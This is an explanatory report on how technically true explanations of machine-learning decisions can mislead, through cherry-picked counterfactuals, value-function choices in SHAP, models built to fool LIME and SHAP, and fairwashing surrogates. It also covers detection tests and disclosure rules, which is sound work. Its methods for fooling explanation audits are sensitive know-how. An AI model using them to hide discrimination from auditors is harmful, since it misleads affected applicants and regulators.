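# Detecting and deterring technically true but misleading explanations of model behavior

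## What makes a true explanation misleading

Lenders, employers and public bodies now make many decisions with machine-learning models too complex for a person to read. The organisation responsible for a decision may explain it with a shorter description of why the model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. Even if every statement in that description is accurate, the reader can still be misled by what the writer chose to include or leave out.

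*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional loan refusal. Bob decides applications with a model that uses each applicant's income, years worked and gender. He turns Alice down, and she asks why, as European data protection law entitles her to. Bob truthfully replies that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob did not tell her that her first application would also have been approved if it had listed her as male and nothing else had changed.

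Alice now believes that the decision was based on money and experience. She has lost two years. She also does not know that she may have had grounds to contest the refusal, because gender is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids or limits decisions based on it.

Bob is the explanation provider, the person or organisation that produces the explanation and chooses its contents. Alice is the recipient. An auditor would be someone outside Bob's control who checks his model or his explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) points out that the provider need not own the model. The provider may also have no power to change the model, and Bob did not need that power to give his reply.

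### The kinds of explanation

A few models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, a provider can use several kinds of explanation.

- A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that someone builds to imitate the complex one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. A surrogate for Bob's model could ignore gender and still match it on most applicants.
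- A feature attribution is a list of scores that divides one output among the input features: so much for income, so much for years worked, so much for gender. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods.
- A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Bob's reply is one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave such explanations three purposes: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.
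- An account in words is a prose rationale, which a language model may write about its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on such self-explanations, warns that an account can convince readers without reflecting the factors that influenced the output.
- A company's report on its system describes, for investors, customers or regulators, what the system does and how well it performs. No algorithm generates it, so the selection is editorial from start to finish.

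All of these leave out most of the model, and there is usually more than one accurate way to do so. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual algorithms on a single refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm reversed the refusal by changing only the bank-account entry, another by changing only the figure for other investments, and a third by changing all fourteen features, including sex. A provider therefore has to choose an explanation, and doing so is not a sign of bad faith.

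### Four explanations that can look alike

The clearest case of a misleading explanation is a false one. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) made false explanations by taking ordinary feature attributions and zeroing the scores of chosen words, such as those related to gender or race. A zero score implies that the feature played no part in the decision, and a single pair of cases can refute that. If two applicants differ only in gender and get different decisions, gender mattered. Bob's reply contains no such claim to refute.

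An honest simplification also leaves things out. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, a 2026 paper, starts from the premise that faithful explanations of modern models are usually too complicated to state simply. In its experiment, attributions for several models with similarly low error could differ even on which feature mattered most. Since some omission is unavoidable, the useful test is whether the omission is material, meaning that a reasonable recipient would probably see the whole picture differently if told about it. Bob can simplify by leaving out that his model rounds incomes to the nearest hundred euros, but not by leaving out gender.

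A true explanation can also mislead by accident. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe a robot that displayed raw numbers from its planning software as explanations of its moves. They showed the numbers in good faith, but viewers with and without a background in AI took them as a sign of intelligence. Ehsan and Riedl contrast such pitfalls with dark patterns, which designers build to trick people, and add that anyone who knows of a pitfall can use it to trick people deliberately. The effect therefore stops being accidental if a provider learns how readers misunderstand its wording and keeps the wording because the misunderstanding suits it.

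The remaining case is a true explanation that a provider chooses to mislead the recipient. Goethals and colleagues describe it as "technically correct" but selected to serve the provider's interests over the recipient's.

The last two can be identical word for word. If Bob's software had stopped at the first counterfactual it found, Bob would never have seen the one about gender, but Alice would have received the same reply and formed the same false belief. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out whether Bob had seen the other result, what rule he was following and when he adopted it, and whether he also leaves gender out of his replies to other people.

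In the example, Bob had said he prefers explanations that change fewer features. His reply changes two and the alternative changes one, so he broke his own rule. Hinns and colleagues call this cherry-picking, which means reporting an explanation that is not the best one under the rule the provider was supposed to follow. The rule is part of what they call the explanation specification, which consists of the model, method, settings, random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and ranking.

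Evidence of this kind has two weaknesses. First, a provider can look at the results before announcing the rule for choosing an explanation. Hinns and colleagues work through a case with five candidate explanations. A rule that favors the fewest changes selects one that alters gender, while a rule based on an ordinary measure of distance selects one that does not. Either rule would seem reasonable to an outsider. Second, the results depend partly on chance. Using a common counterfactual tool, Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could alter any feature with runs that could not alter sensitive ones. The restricted runs changed fewer features on average in 25 of 100 paired comparisons, so a provider who hides gender does not reliably produce worse-looking explanations. Dated code, run logs and internal messages are better evidence of intent than the explanation.

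An explanation can also mislead its recipient without cherry-picking. If Bob's rule had been to report only changes that an applicant can make, his reply about income would have followed it fully. That rule is sensible for someone who wants to succeed next time, and the reply did help Alice do that. But it leaves out the one fact that matters to someone deciding whether to contest the refusal.

### Why truth does not settle the matter

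People infer more from a statement than its literal meaning. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of how they do this. Grice argued that people in conversation ordinarily expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, which he called the Cooperative Principle. He divided it into maxims of quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more), quality (do not say what you believe is false or have no evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). In his best-known example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply doesn't state that the friend is dishonest, but the listener infers that this is being suggested, because they assume the mention of prison has a point.

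Alice does the same. She asked why Bob refused her, and she assumes that his answer is as informative as her question requires. She concludes that he has no simpler or more troubling reason, since he would have given it. Her reasoning is valid, but her conclusion is false because Bob kept the maxim of quality and broke the maxim of quantity. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is "liable to mislead". He distinguished this from opting out, where the speaker makes plain that he will not say more, so the listener at least knows that something is missing.

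Cooperation in Grice's sense requires only that two people share an immediate aim. They can mend a car together while each plans to drive off in it and strand the other. A bank and a refused applicant share such an aim when the applicant asks for reasons and the bank replies, even though Goethals and colleagues class a disputed loan refusal as an adversarial setting, unlike that of data scientists debugging their own company's model. Perhaps Alice should have been warier in that setting, and Grice was unsure whether he could show that it is always rational to expect cooperation. But she had nothing to check Bob's reply against.

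Philosophers disagree about whether a true but misleading statement is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. In one of its examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied under the traditional definition. Some philosophers count any statement made to deceive as a lie, and others count any statement that implies something the speaker believes is false. The dispute is about the word "lie", and Mary is trying to deceive John under any of these definitions.

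Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie because the statements are true, and from a lie of omission because the speaker actively shapes the listener's belief.

In the first experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants chose between telling the truth and flatly denying any problems. Others chose between the truth and a palter, a true but misleading answer, which was that the car drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather. In the second group, 71% chose to mislead, compared with 55% in the first, even though under the rules the palter had a 60% chance of leading to a sale and the lie had 80%. Participants rated the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12 on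 a seven-point scale of ethics.

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, worked about as well as lying in a face-to-face study. In the study, 80 students sold land to a trained buyer who secretly planned a commercial development. When the buyer admitted the plan, 92% of sellers believed the development would be commercial. Only 8% believed this when the buyer said only that "we have only ever developed residential property before", and 3% did when the buyer lied outright. The difference between the palter and the lie could easily be due to chance. The sample was small, but the gap between the honest answer and the palter was very large.

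In another experiment, people who played the palterer rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7, while people on the receiving end of the same words rated the palterer's ethics at 2.49. In a final experiment, participants judged their own palter more harshly when it answered a direct question (2.74) than when they had volunteered it (3.41). Bob's reply, like most explanations of a refusal, answers a direct question.

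These experiments concern cars and land, and nobody in them was explaining a model on behalf of an organisation. If the pattern carries over, an employee who would never sign a false letter might sign Bob's with a fairly clear conscience. A provider's sincere belief in its own honesty would then be weak evidence that its explanations aren't misleading.

Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denied any misconduct in an interview with Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data, three of her co-authors state that she helped collect data only for a pilot survey of executives and not for any of the main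 experiments, while the fourth did not know.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to qualify it. Unlike paltering, it does not require intent to mislead. US securities law has a rule against half-truths. In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, Langevoort (2025) treats this rule as a curb on artful paltering by companies.

### What a provider can adjust

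The provider's broadest choice is which explanation method to use. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider whose surrogate model reveals an awkward pattern. If the pattern barely shows in partial dependence plots, which chart how the average output changes as one feature varies, the provider can publish those instead. Settings within a method also matter. LIME's scores, for instance, depend on how many artificial variations of the case the program tries. Switching methods from one applicant to the next would be conspicuous, since a chart looks nothing like a sentence about income, but a change of settings is not visible.

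The provider can also choose among results. Some counterfactual tools return several answers at once, and the provider can pick the one it likes. Others give a different answer on each run, so the provider can keep running them until a convenient one appears.

An explanation's level of detail can also mislead. Bob could report that his model approves 70% of applicants and omit that the figure is far lower for women. Or he could write that Alice's "overall profile" fell short, which is accurate but doesn't mention that the profile includes her gender.

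Adding information can also mislead because, as Grice noticed, listeners may assume that surplus information has some point. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, a 2026 user study, exploited this assumption on purpose. The researchers built a deliberately biased model to predict who would pass the bar exam, then wrote explanations around correct but unhelpful data. One technique was to add complicated detail that had no bearing on the prediction. Another was to show three similar candidates with their real exam results, where a reader would expect the model's predictions. Those results gave no information about how the model treats people.

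Bob used the simplest method, which is to leave out a decisive factor. Leaving it out misled Alice only because he also told her something true. If he had refused to give her any reason, that would have been a pure omission. He might have breached a duty to explain, but she would have known that she did not have the answer.

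## Feature attributions: many correct scores for one decision

Bob misled Alice by leaving gender out of his reply. A feature attribution makes this omission harder because it scores every feature, including gender. But the score depends on choices that the recipient rarely sees, so Bob could pick a method that gives gender a small or zero score without falsifying anything.

### What a Shapley value measures

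SHAP scores features using a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose that someone reveals an applicant's features one at a time, in random order, and after each one writes down the output they now expect from the model. Each feature moves that expectation up or down when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders. For a model with $d$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

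$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any subset that excludes $i$. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the total gets zero, and each feature's score in a sum of two games is the sum of its scores in the two games.

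The proof leaves open the value function, $v$, which gives the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A lender cannot run its model on a person who has an income but no age, so someone has to decide what goes in the empty places. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common ways to do it:

- Independent replacement fills the gaps with values from other people, whether or not those values fit with what is already known about the applicant.
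- Conditioning averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known features.
- A single baseline fills every gap from one fixed reference case, such as the average applicant.

Independent replacement and conditioning give the same scores only if the features are all independent of one another. Features of real people rarely are.

### Two correct answers about one applicant

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, a score for the applicant's area ($x_1$) and the applicant's ethnicity ($x_2$), which is a protected attribute. The town is completely segregated, so everyone in one ethnic group has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and everyone in the other has $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. The groups are the same size, so both features average 0. The model does not use ethnicity and outputs the area score as a measure of risk, so $f = x_1$. An applicant with the values (1, 1) gets a risk score of 1, and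 the lender turns her down.

The two ways of filling gaps give these expected outputs:

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Area only | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. With independent replacement, knowing her ethnicity does not help, because the method fills in her area from the whole town and the average is 0. With conditioning, the method fills in her area only from people of her ethnicity, who all have an area score of 1.

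Two features can be added in two possible orders. Under independent replacement, adding area changes the expectation by 1 in either order and adding ethnicity never changes it, so the scores for area and ethnicity are (1, 0). Under conditioning, adding the first feature changes the expectation by 1, whichever feature it is, and adding the second changes it by 0, so averaging over both orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

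If the lender reports (1, 0), it can truthfully write that ethnicity contributed nothing to her risk score, because changing the ethnicity entry on her form would leave the formula's output at 1. But she may well conclude that ethnicity has no bearing on who gets a loan, when in fact the lender refuses everyone in her group and accepts everyone in the other.

The scores (1/2, 1/2) correctly measure how much each feature reveals about the output. Anyone who knew only an applicant's ethnicity could predict every decision the lender makes. But a reader could falsely infer that the lender's formula uses ethnicity and that removing it would halve her risk score, when removing it would change nothing.

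Now suppose the lender's model uses ethnicity and ignores area. Independent replacement gives (0, 1), which shows that the model uses ethnicity. Conditioning still gives (1/2, 1/2), and if the lender's records held a third column that always matched the other two, it would give ethnicity only 1/3. A lender therefore has a reason to prefer whichever method gives ethnicity the lower score, which is conditioning if its model uses ethnicity directly and independent replacement if its model uses only area. An outsider who sees (1/2, 1/2) cannot tell which of the two features the model uses.

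The choice also matters in ordinary software, even when the correlation isn't perfect. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision-tree models, has a setting that offers two ways of filling gaps, and they give different scores whenever features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the value function hasn't reported a definite quantity.

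Using a single baseline leaves even more room to choose among correct scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a job and a clean payment record, and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with both, each feature gets half the credit if the baseline is a person with neither, but the payment record gets all of it if the baseline is a person with a job and a bad record.

A baseline can also give a score of zero to a feature that the model weighs heavily. This happens when the applicant and the baseline share the same value for that feature, because filling in the baseline's value then changes nothing. If Bob compared Alice with a typical woman whose application he approved, gender would score zero. That score is correct, because gender does not explain why the two women got different answers, but it is not what Alice wanted to know.

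### How much the scores vary

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four attribution methods to a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. LIME gave the patient's body mass index a positive score, meaning that it pushed the prediction towards diabetes, while SHAP gave it a negative score.

Conflicts of this kind are common. Krishna and colleagues, who named the disagreement problem in 2022, compared six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction in that comparison was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Goethals and colleagues cite the same work as finding that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by personal preference or some other arbitrary rule.

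The methods measure different things, so some of this disagreement is not error. Researchers can measure the error only if they know the right scores, and nobody knows them for real data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore generated artificial data from known rules. In the hardest task, only six of the 20 features mattered, and most of those six mattered in combination with another. SHAP's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.47 with the right ranking, and LIME's had a correlation of 0.23. SHAP gave half of its total score to features that were not in the rule, and LIME gave them 63%.

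Those figures probably overstate the error. The correct scores were based on the rule that generated the data, but the methods were explaining a neural network trained on that data. The network had fitted its training examples perfectly, including the noise, so it may have been using some of the irrelevant features. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, was also proposing a new method, which did best on most of the measures.

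A provider can also get different scores by choosing a different model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained five models, four built from decision trees and one linear, on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study compared their SHAP scores only on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common.

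One of the datasets is used to predict people's incomes from census records. For 200 people on whom a tree model and the linear model agreed, the tree model's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the linear model's were education, sex and age. A provider worried about a finding of sex discrimination could deploy the tree model, report its top three features accurately and never mention sex. Sex could still have influenced the predictions, because the relationship column contains the values "husband" and "wife" and so carries much of the same information, as the area score did in the segregated town.

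Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement. A tree can represent a case where the effect of one feature depends on another, and a linear model can't, so more data will not bring their scores together. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Retraining one type of tree model with new random seeds gave a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between that type and the linear model. But a perfect 1.000 suggests that the new seeds did not change the model at all, which makes this a weak test of retraining.
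- Pairs of neural networks, which are the same type of model, still fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases.
- The study used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the linear model, and the two can fill gaps differently. With LIME, on five datasets, the difference between same-type and mixed pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana puts this down to LIME's own reliance on linear approximations.

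So the choice of model may not account for all of the 76.8%. The cause matters less to a recipient, because the provider chooses both the model and the version of SHAP. The figure is still a fair guide to how often the recipient could have received a different list of main reasons for the same decision.

### What no attribution method can do

Better methods would still leave the provider a choice of scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a one-feature model whose output is $1 - e^{-5x}$. The applicant has $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, so any method whose scores add up to the total has to give the feature 0.993. But the curve is almost flat by then, with a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. If $x$ is income, the applicant might take a score of 0.993 as a sign that she should earn more, when earning more would gain her almost nothing. A score that described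 the effect of a small raise would have to be close to 0.034, so no single score can both describe that effect and add up to the total.

As Sarpong and Commey summarize it, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy three reasonable requirements at once: the scores add up to the total, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each, and the scores meet a test of faithfulness to how the model behaves. We therefore can't fairly expect a provider to use the one correct method, but we can expect it to state which question its scores answer.

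*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) goes further and argues that explanations made after the fact, without access to a model's internals, can never certify that the model reasons about different groups in the same way. An auditor can't tell from records alone whether group membership changed the result or something correlated with it did, and has to make assumptions about causes to separate the two. In the segregated town, for example, a model that uses area and a model that uses ethnicity make the same decision about every resident.

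A high score for a protected attribute is still a good reason to investigate a model, even though a low score is weak evidence for clearing it. When the lender used ethnicity directly, for example, independent replacement gave scores of (0, 1).

### What a provider could change, and why it would

Goethals and colleagues list what a provider could alter between the training data and the recipient of an explanation. A provider that controls the whole system could alter the training data, the model or the input being explained. For example, a change to an image that is too small to notice can change which pixels the explanation marks as important without changing the prediction. A provider that controls only the last step can still choose the explanation method, its settings and which result to present.

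They see three main motives. The first is to avoid liability. A provider might use an explanation to make an unfair model look fair, which is called fairwashing, or to shift blame. For example, the maker of a self-driving car that crashed could publish the explanation that points to human error rather than the one that points to a design flaw.

Another motive is to promote a belief. Goethals and colleagues imagine a group that wants stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The group could publicise the weight of language skills and employment history and play down the weight of government support. The third motive is profit. A rejected job applicant might see an advertisement for a Python course beside an explanation that knowing the programming language would have earned an interview.

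These are scenarios, not documented cases, but they show that the recipient of an explanation isn't always a person contesting a decision. In the immigration example, the recipient is the public, which has no decision to appeal and little reason to ask for a second explanation. Goethals and colleagues also recognize that a provider may have good intentions, such as avoiding explanations likely to reinforce a stereotype, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that choice.

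### Scores about people who do not exist

Independent replacement finds the applicant's scores in the segregated town by keeping her ethnicity and substituting another resident's area. Half the time this produces the values (-1, 1), which match nobody in the town because they describe someone of her ethnicity living in the other group's area.

Other methods also run the model on artificial cases. LIME makes many variations of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A partial dependence plot gives everyone in a dataset the same value for one feature, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. This can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

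The model was not trained on such people, and no real decision depends on its outputs for them. A score can therefore be correct for the inputs the method tried but wrong about how the model behaves in use.

This can happen by accident, but a dishonest provider can also exploit it. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP produce explanations in which the protected attribute looks unimportant. The provider of such a model could hand over the unaltered output of standard software and truthfully describe it as such. Baniecki and colleagues showed that tampering with training data can distort partial dependence plots.

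A partial dependence plot can mislead even without tampering. Suppose that a career break raises men's scores and lowers women's scores by the same amount, and that the dataset has as many men as women. The average effect is zero, so the plot shows a flat line. The line is correct, but most readers would take it to mean that career breaks make no difference, even though a break changes every applicant's score. Separate plots for men and women would show the two opposite effects.

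### Checking scores against real inputs

One remedy is to compute scores only from inputs that resemble real ones. This requires conditioning the replaced values on the features that are kept, which takes more work than replacing them independently. An auditor has to estimate how the features vary together, or train a second model to fill in plausible values, which must itself be checked.

Conditioning also gives credit to features that the model never uses, as it did with ethnicity in the town. An auditor can learn more by computing both versions. In the town, the independent scores (1, 0) show that the model ignores ethnicity, and the conditional scores (1/2, 1/2) show that ethnicity helps predict its decisions. The independent version is unreliable, however, if someone has built the model to respond oddly to artificial inputs.

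Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs in a different way. They propose AXE, a test that rates an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output. An auditor goes through the dataset and does the following for each person:

1. Take the features with the largest scores in that person's explanation. The auditor decides how many to take.
2. Find the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
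3. Use the model's outputs for those people to predict its output for this person.
4. Compare the prediction with the real output.

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a model decides by gender. If the explanation names income, the predictions will be poor, because people with similar incomes got mixed results. The predictions will be nearly perfect if the explanation names gender. The auditor needs the data, the model's outputs and the explanations, but doesn't need to see inside the model.

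Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models of the kind Slack and colleagues had described. Each model decided by gender or race alone and was built to fool either LIME or SHAP. The data covered German credit applicants, American criminal defendants, and crime in American communities. For each model, the researchers wrote some explanations that named the protected attribute and others that named a decoy feature. Across all ten models, AXE gave the honest explanations scores of at least 0.95 and the decoys at most 0.77.

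They also tried two older measures, which are based on how much the output changes when a feature is changed. One failed on three of the ten models and the other on seven. Both rely on artificial inputs, so a model that fools LIME or SHAP can fool these measures too. In a separate comparison, the measures gave good ratings to randomly generated scores.

The result is strong for the kind of deception tested. But the decoys predicted the decision poorly, and a careful provider would name a decoy that predicts it better. In the segregated town, an explanation naming area and one naming ethnicity would both get a perfect AXE score, whichever feature the model used. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, and a close proxy predicts it just as well as the real cause.

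The difficulty extends beyond one test. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for judging explanations of models that make similar predictions. Two of its principles are that explanations should differ if the models work by different internal mechanisms, and that they should not differ if the models behave differently only on unrealistic inputs. These principles conflict for the town's two possible models, which work by different mechanisms but behave differently only on unrealistic inputs. AXE follows the second principle. It can catch a provider that blames an irrelevant feature, but not one that blames the applicant's area when the model used her ethnicity.

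### Making the provider show its choices

Since no test settles which scores are right, a provider should at least disclose how it got them. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items and fill it in for an invented credit-risk model:

| What to report | Entry for the credit-risk model |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output to explain | A large set of decision trees; probability of default |
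| 2. What counts as a feature | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Rule for filling gaps | Independent replacement |
| 5. Method of calculation | TreeSHAP |
| 6. Mathematical conditions that the scores meet | Shapley's four conditions and three related ones |
| 7. Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, so no sampling error |
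| 8. Sanity check | Passed: a model with random weights gives very different scores |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Average squared error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of random noise |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect |

The third, fourth and tenth items do the most to counter misleading scores. If Bob had to disclose his baseline, a reader could see that he had compared Alice only with another woman. The lender in the segregated town would have to report that it used independent replacement and that area and ethnicity always match. A regulator who read those two entries would know not to treat ethnicity's score of zero as a sign of equal treatment, but an applicant probably would not unless someone explained it to her.

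Scores fail the sanity check if they stay the same when random numbers replace the model's weights, because such scores cannot describe the model. Scores that pass may still be uninformative. The ninth item is also easy to leave incomplete. Sarpong and Commey ask for one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but their own credit example reports only faithfulness.

The checklist is a proposal for researchers, not an agreed standard. It covers which settings the provider used, but not when the provider chose them or what results other settings would have given. A provider could therefore try twenty baselines, keep the most flattering one and still fill in all ten items truthfully. Adding entries for the date of the choice and the results of the alternatives would make this kind of selection harder.

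In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want regulation to require providers to disclose the explanation method and its settings. They accept that this would leave some room for manipulation, but providers would find it harder to keep changing their approach. In the long term, they want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with independent auditors to check, and they want high-stakes decisions to rely more on models simple enough to read directly.

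Disclosure also helps an auditor who has two conflicting sets of scores. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both sets explain the same output and divide it among the same features. The auditor then compares the baselines and the rules for filling gaps, and then measures how much of the difference comes from approximation. The conflict counts as a real disagreement between methods only if all of these settings match and approximation doesn't explain the difference. Without the provider's settings, the auditor can't go beyond the first step.

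None of this shows the recipient how another equally good model's decision would be explained. For that, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between explanations of the same decision by several models that agree on it. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of the first four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests that providers report an explanation with confidence only when the score is above 0.7, and never treat a single explanation as definitive when it is below 0.5.

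The cutoffs come from the study's own data and have no statistical guarantee. Agreement between models also doesn't prove honesty, because several models can all rely on the same proxy. The score needs no further training, so it takes little extra work for a provider that compared several models before deploying one, but a provider that trained only one model has no others to compare it with.

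## Surrogate models that make an unfair model look fair

A provider that does not want to publish its model can publish a surrogate instead. But many surrogates can imitate the same model about equally well, and some look much fairer than the model is.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term and defined it as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. To demonstrate it, they trained a complex model on each of two datasets and measured each model's unfairness as the difference in how often it made a given prediction for two groups. They then had a program search for rule lists that agreed with the model but showed a smaller difference. Among the lists with at most half the model's unfairness, they picked the one that agreed with the model most often.

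| Dataset | Prediction | Groups compared by | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (1994 US census) | Earns over $50,000 | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism (Florida, 2013–14) | Reoffends within two years | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The census result is more convincing. The recidivism surrogate disagreed with its model in one case out of four, which is enough reason for a careful reader to reject it. Aïvodji and colleagues used a separate program to rank features by their influence on the output. Gender ranked second in the census model and last in its surrogate.

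In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether surrogates of this kind persuade people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The 41 participants were law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The model was a set of readable rules, so some participants could look at it directly. The others saw one of three surrogates, each with a fidelity between 97% and 99%. Each participant said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

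| What participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| A surrogate with race and gender, plus earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| A surrogate with none of these four features | 70% |
| A surrogate with earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

In an earlier survey, the students had named jail terms and missed court dates as the features they most wanted such a model to use. Each condition had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is too large to attribute to chance. The contrast appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six more students could ask for other explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That suggests follow-up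 questions help, although the sample is tiny.

Aïvodji and colleagues hid part of the gap between two groups' outcomes, while Lakkaraju and Bastani hid which features the model used. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a surrogate can hide a feature even with perfect fidelity. In the segregated town, for example, a surrogate that uses only area makes the same prediction for every resident as a model that uses only ethnicity. In a related result on open language models that researchers study as stand-ins for closed ones, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that two models can agree in their predictions but not in their feature attributions.

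To hide the gap in outcomes, though, a provider has to give up some fidelity. A surrogate with perfect fidelity refuses exactly the people the model refuses, so anyone who counts its refusals by ethnicity will find the whole gap.

### How much fidelity it costs to hide a gap

Suppose a lender's model approves a share $p_m$ of men and $p_w$ of women, and the two shares differ by $D$. The surrogate approves the same share $q$ of both. Moving the men's approval rate from $p_m$ to $q$ means disagreeing with the model about at least $|p_m - q|$ of the men, and the same reasoning applies to the women. If $d_m$ and $d_w$ are the rates of disagreement in the two groups, then

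$$d_m + d_w \;\ge\; |p_m - q| + |p_w - q| \;\ge\; |p_m - p_w| = D$$

If the groups are the same size, the overall disagreement rate is the average of $d_m$ and $d_w$, so it is at least $D/2$. With a gap of 20 percentage points, fidelity cannot exceed 90%.

The ceiling on fidelity is higher if one group is small, because the provider can confine the surrogate's disagreements with the model to that group. Suppose the lender has 900 male and 100 female applicants, and its model approves 630 of the men (70%) and 50 of the women (50%). A surrogate could approve 20 of the women whom the model refused and copy every other decision. It would then approve 70% of each group with 98% fidelity. In general, the ceiling is $1 - sD$, where $s$ is the smaller group's share of the applicants and $D$ is the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

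The lender could truthfully advertise a fidelity of 98%, and most readers would take that to mean the surrogate shows how the lender treats people. Yet the entire gap lies in the 2% of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree. The 20 women have good evidence against the lender, because they qualify under its published rules but its model refused them. But each woman sees only her own case and could easily take it for a rare error.

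Hiding only part of a gap requires less disagreement with the model. If the surrogate still shows a gap of $G$, then $D - G$ replaces $D$ in the formula. The census surrogate cut the gap by 7.2 points, which it could have done while disagreeing with its model in no more than 3.6% of cases. It disagreed in 9.2%, so much of the disagreement probably arose because a short rule list is too simple to match the model closely.

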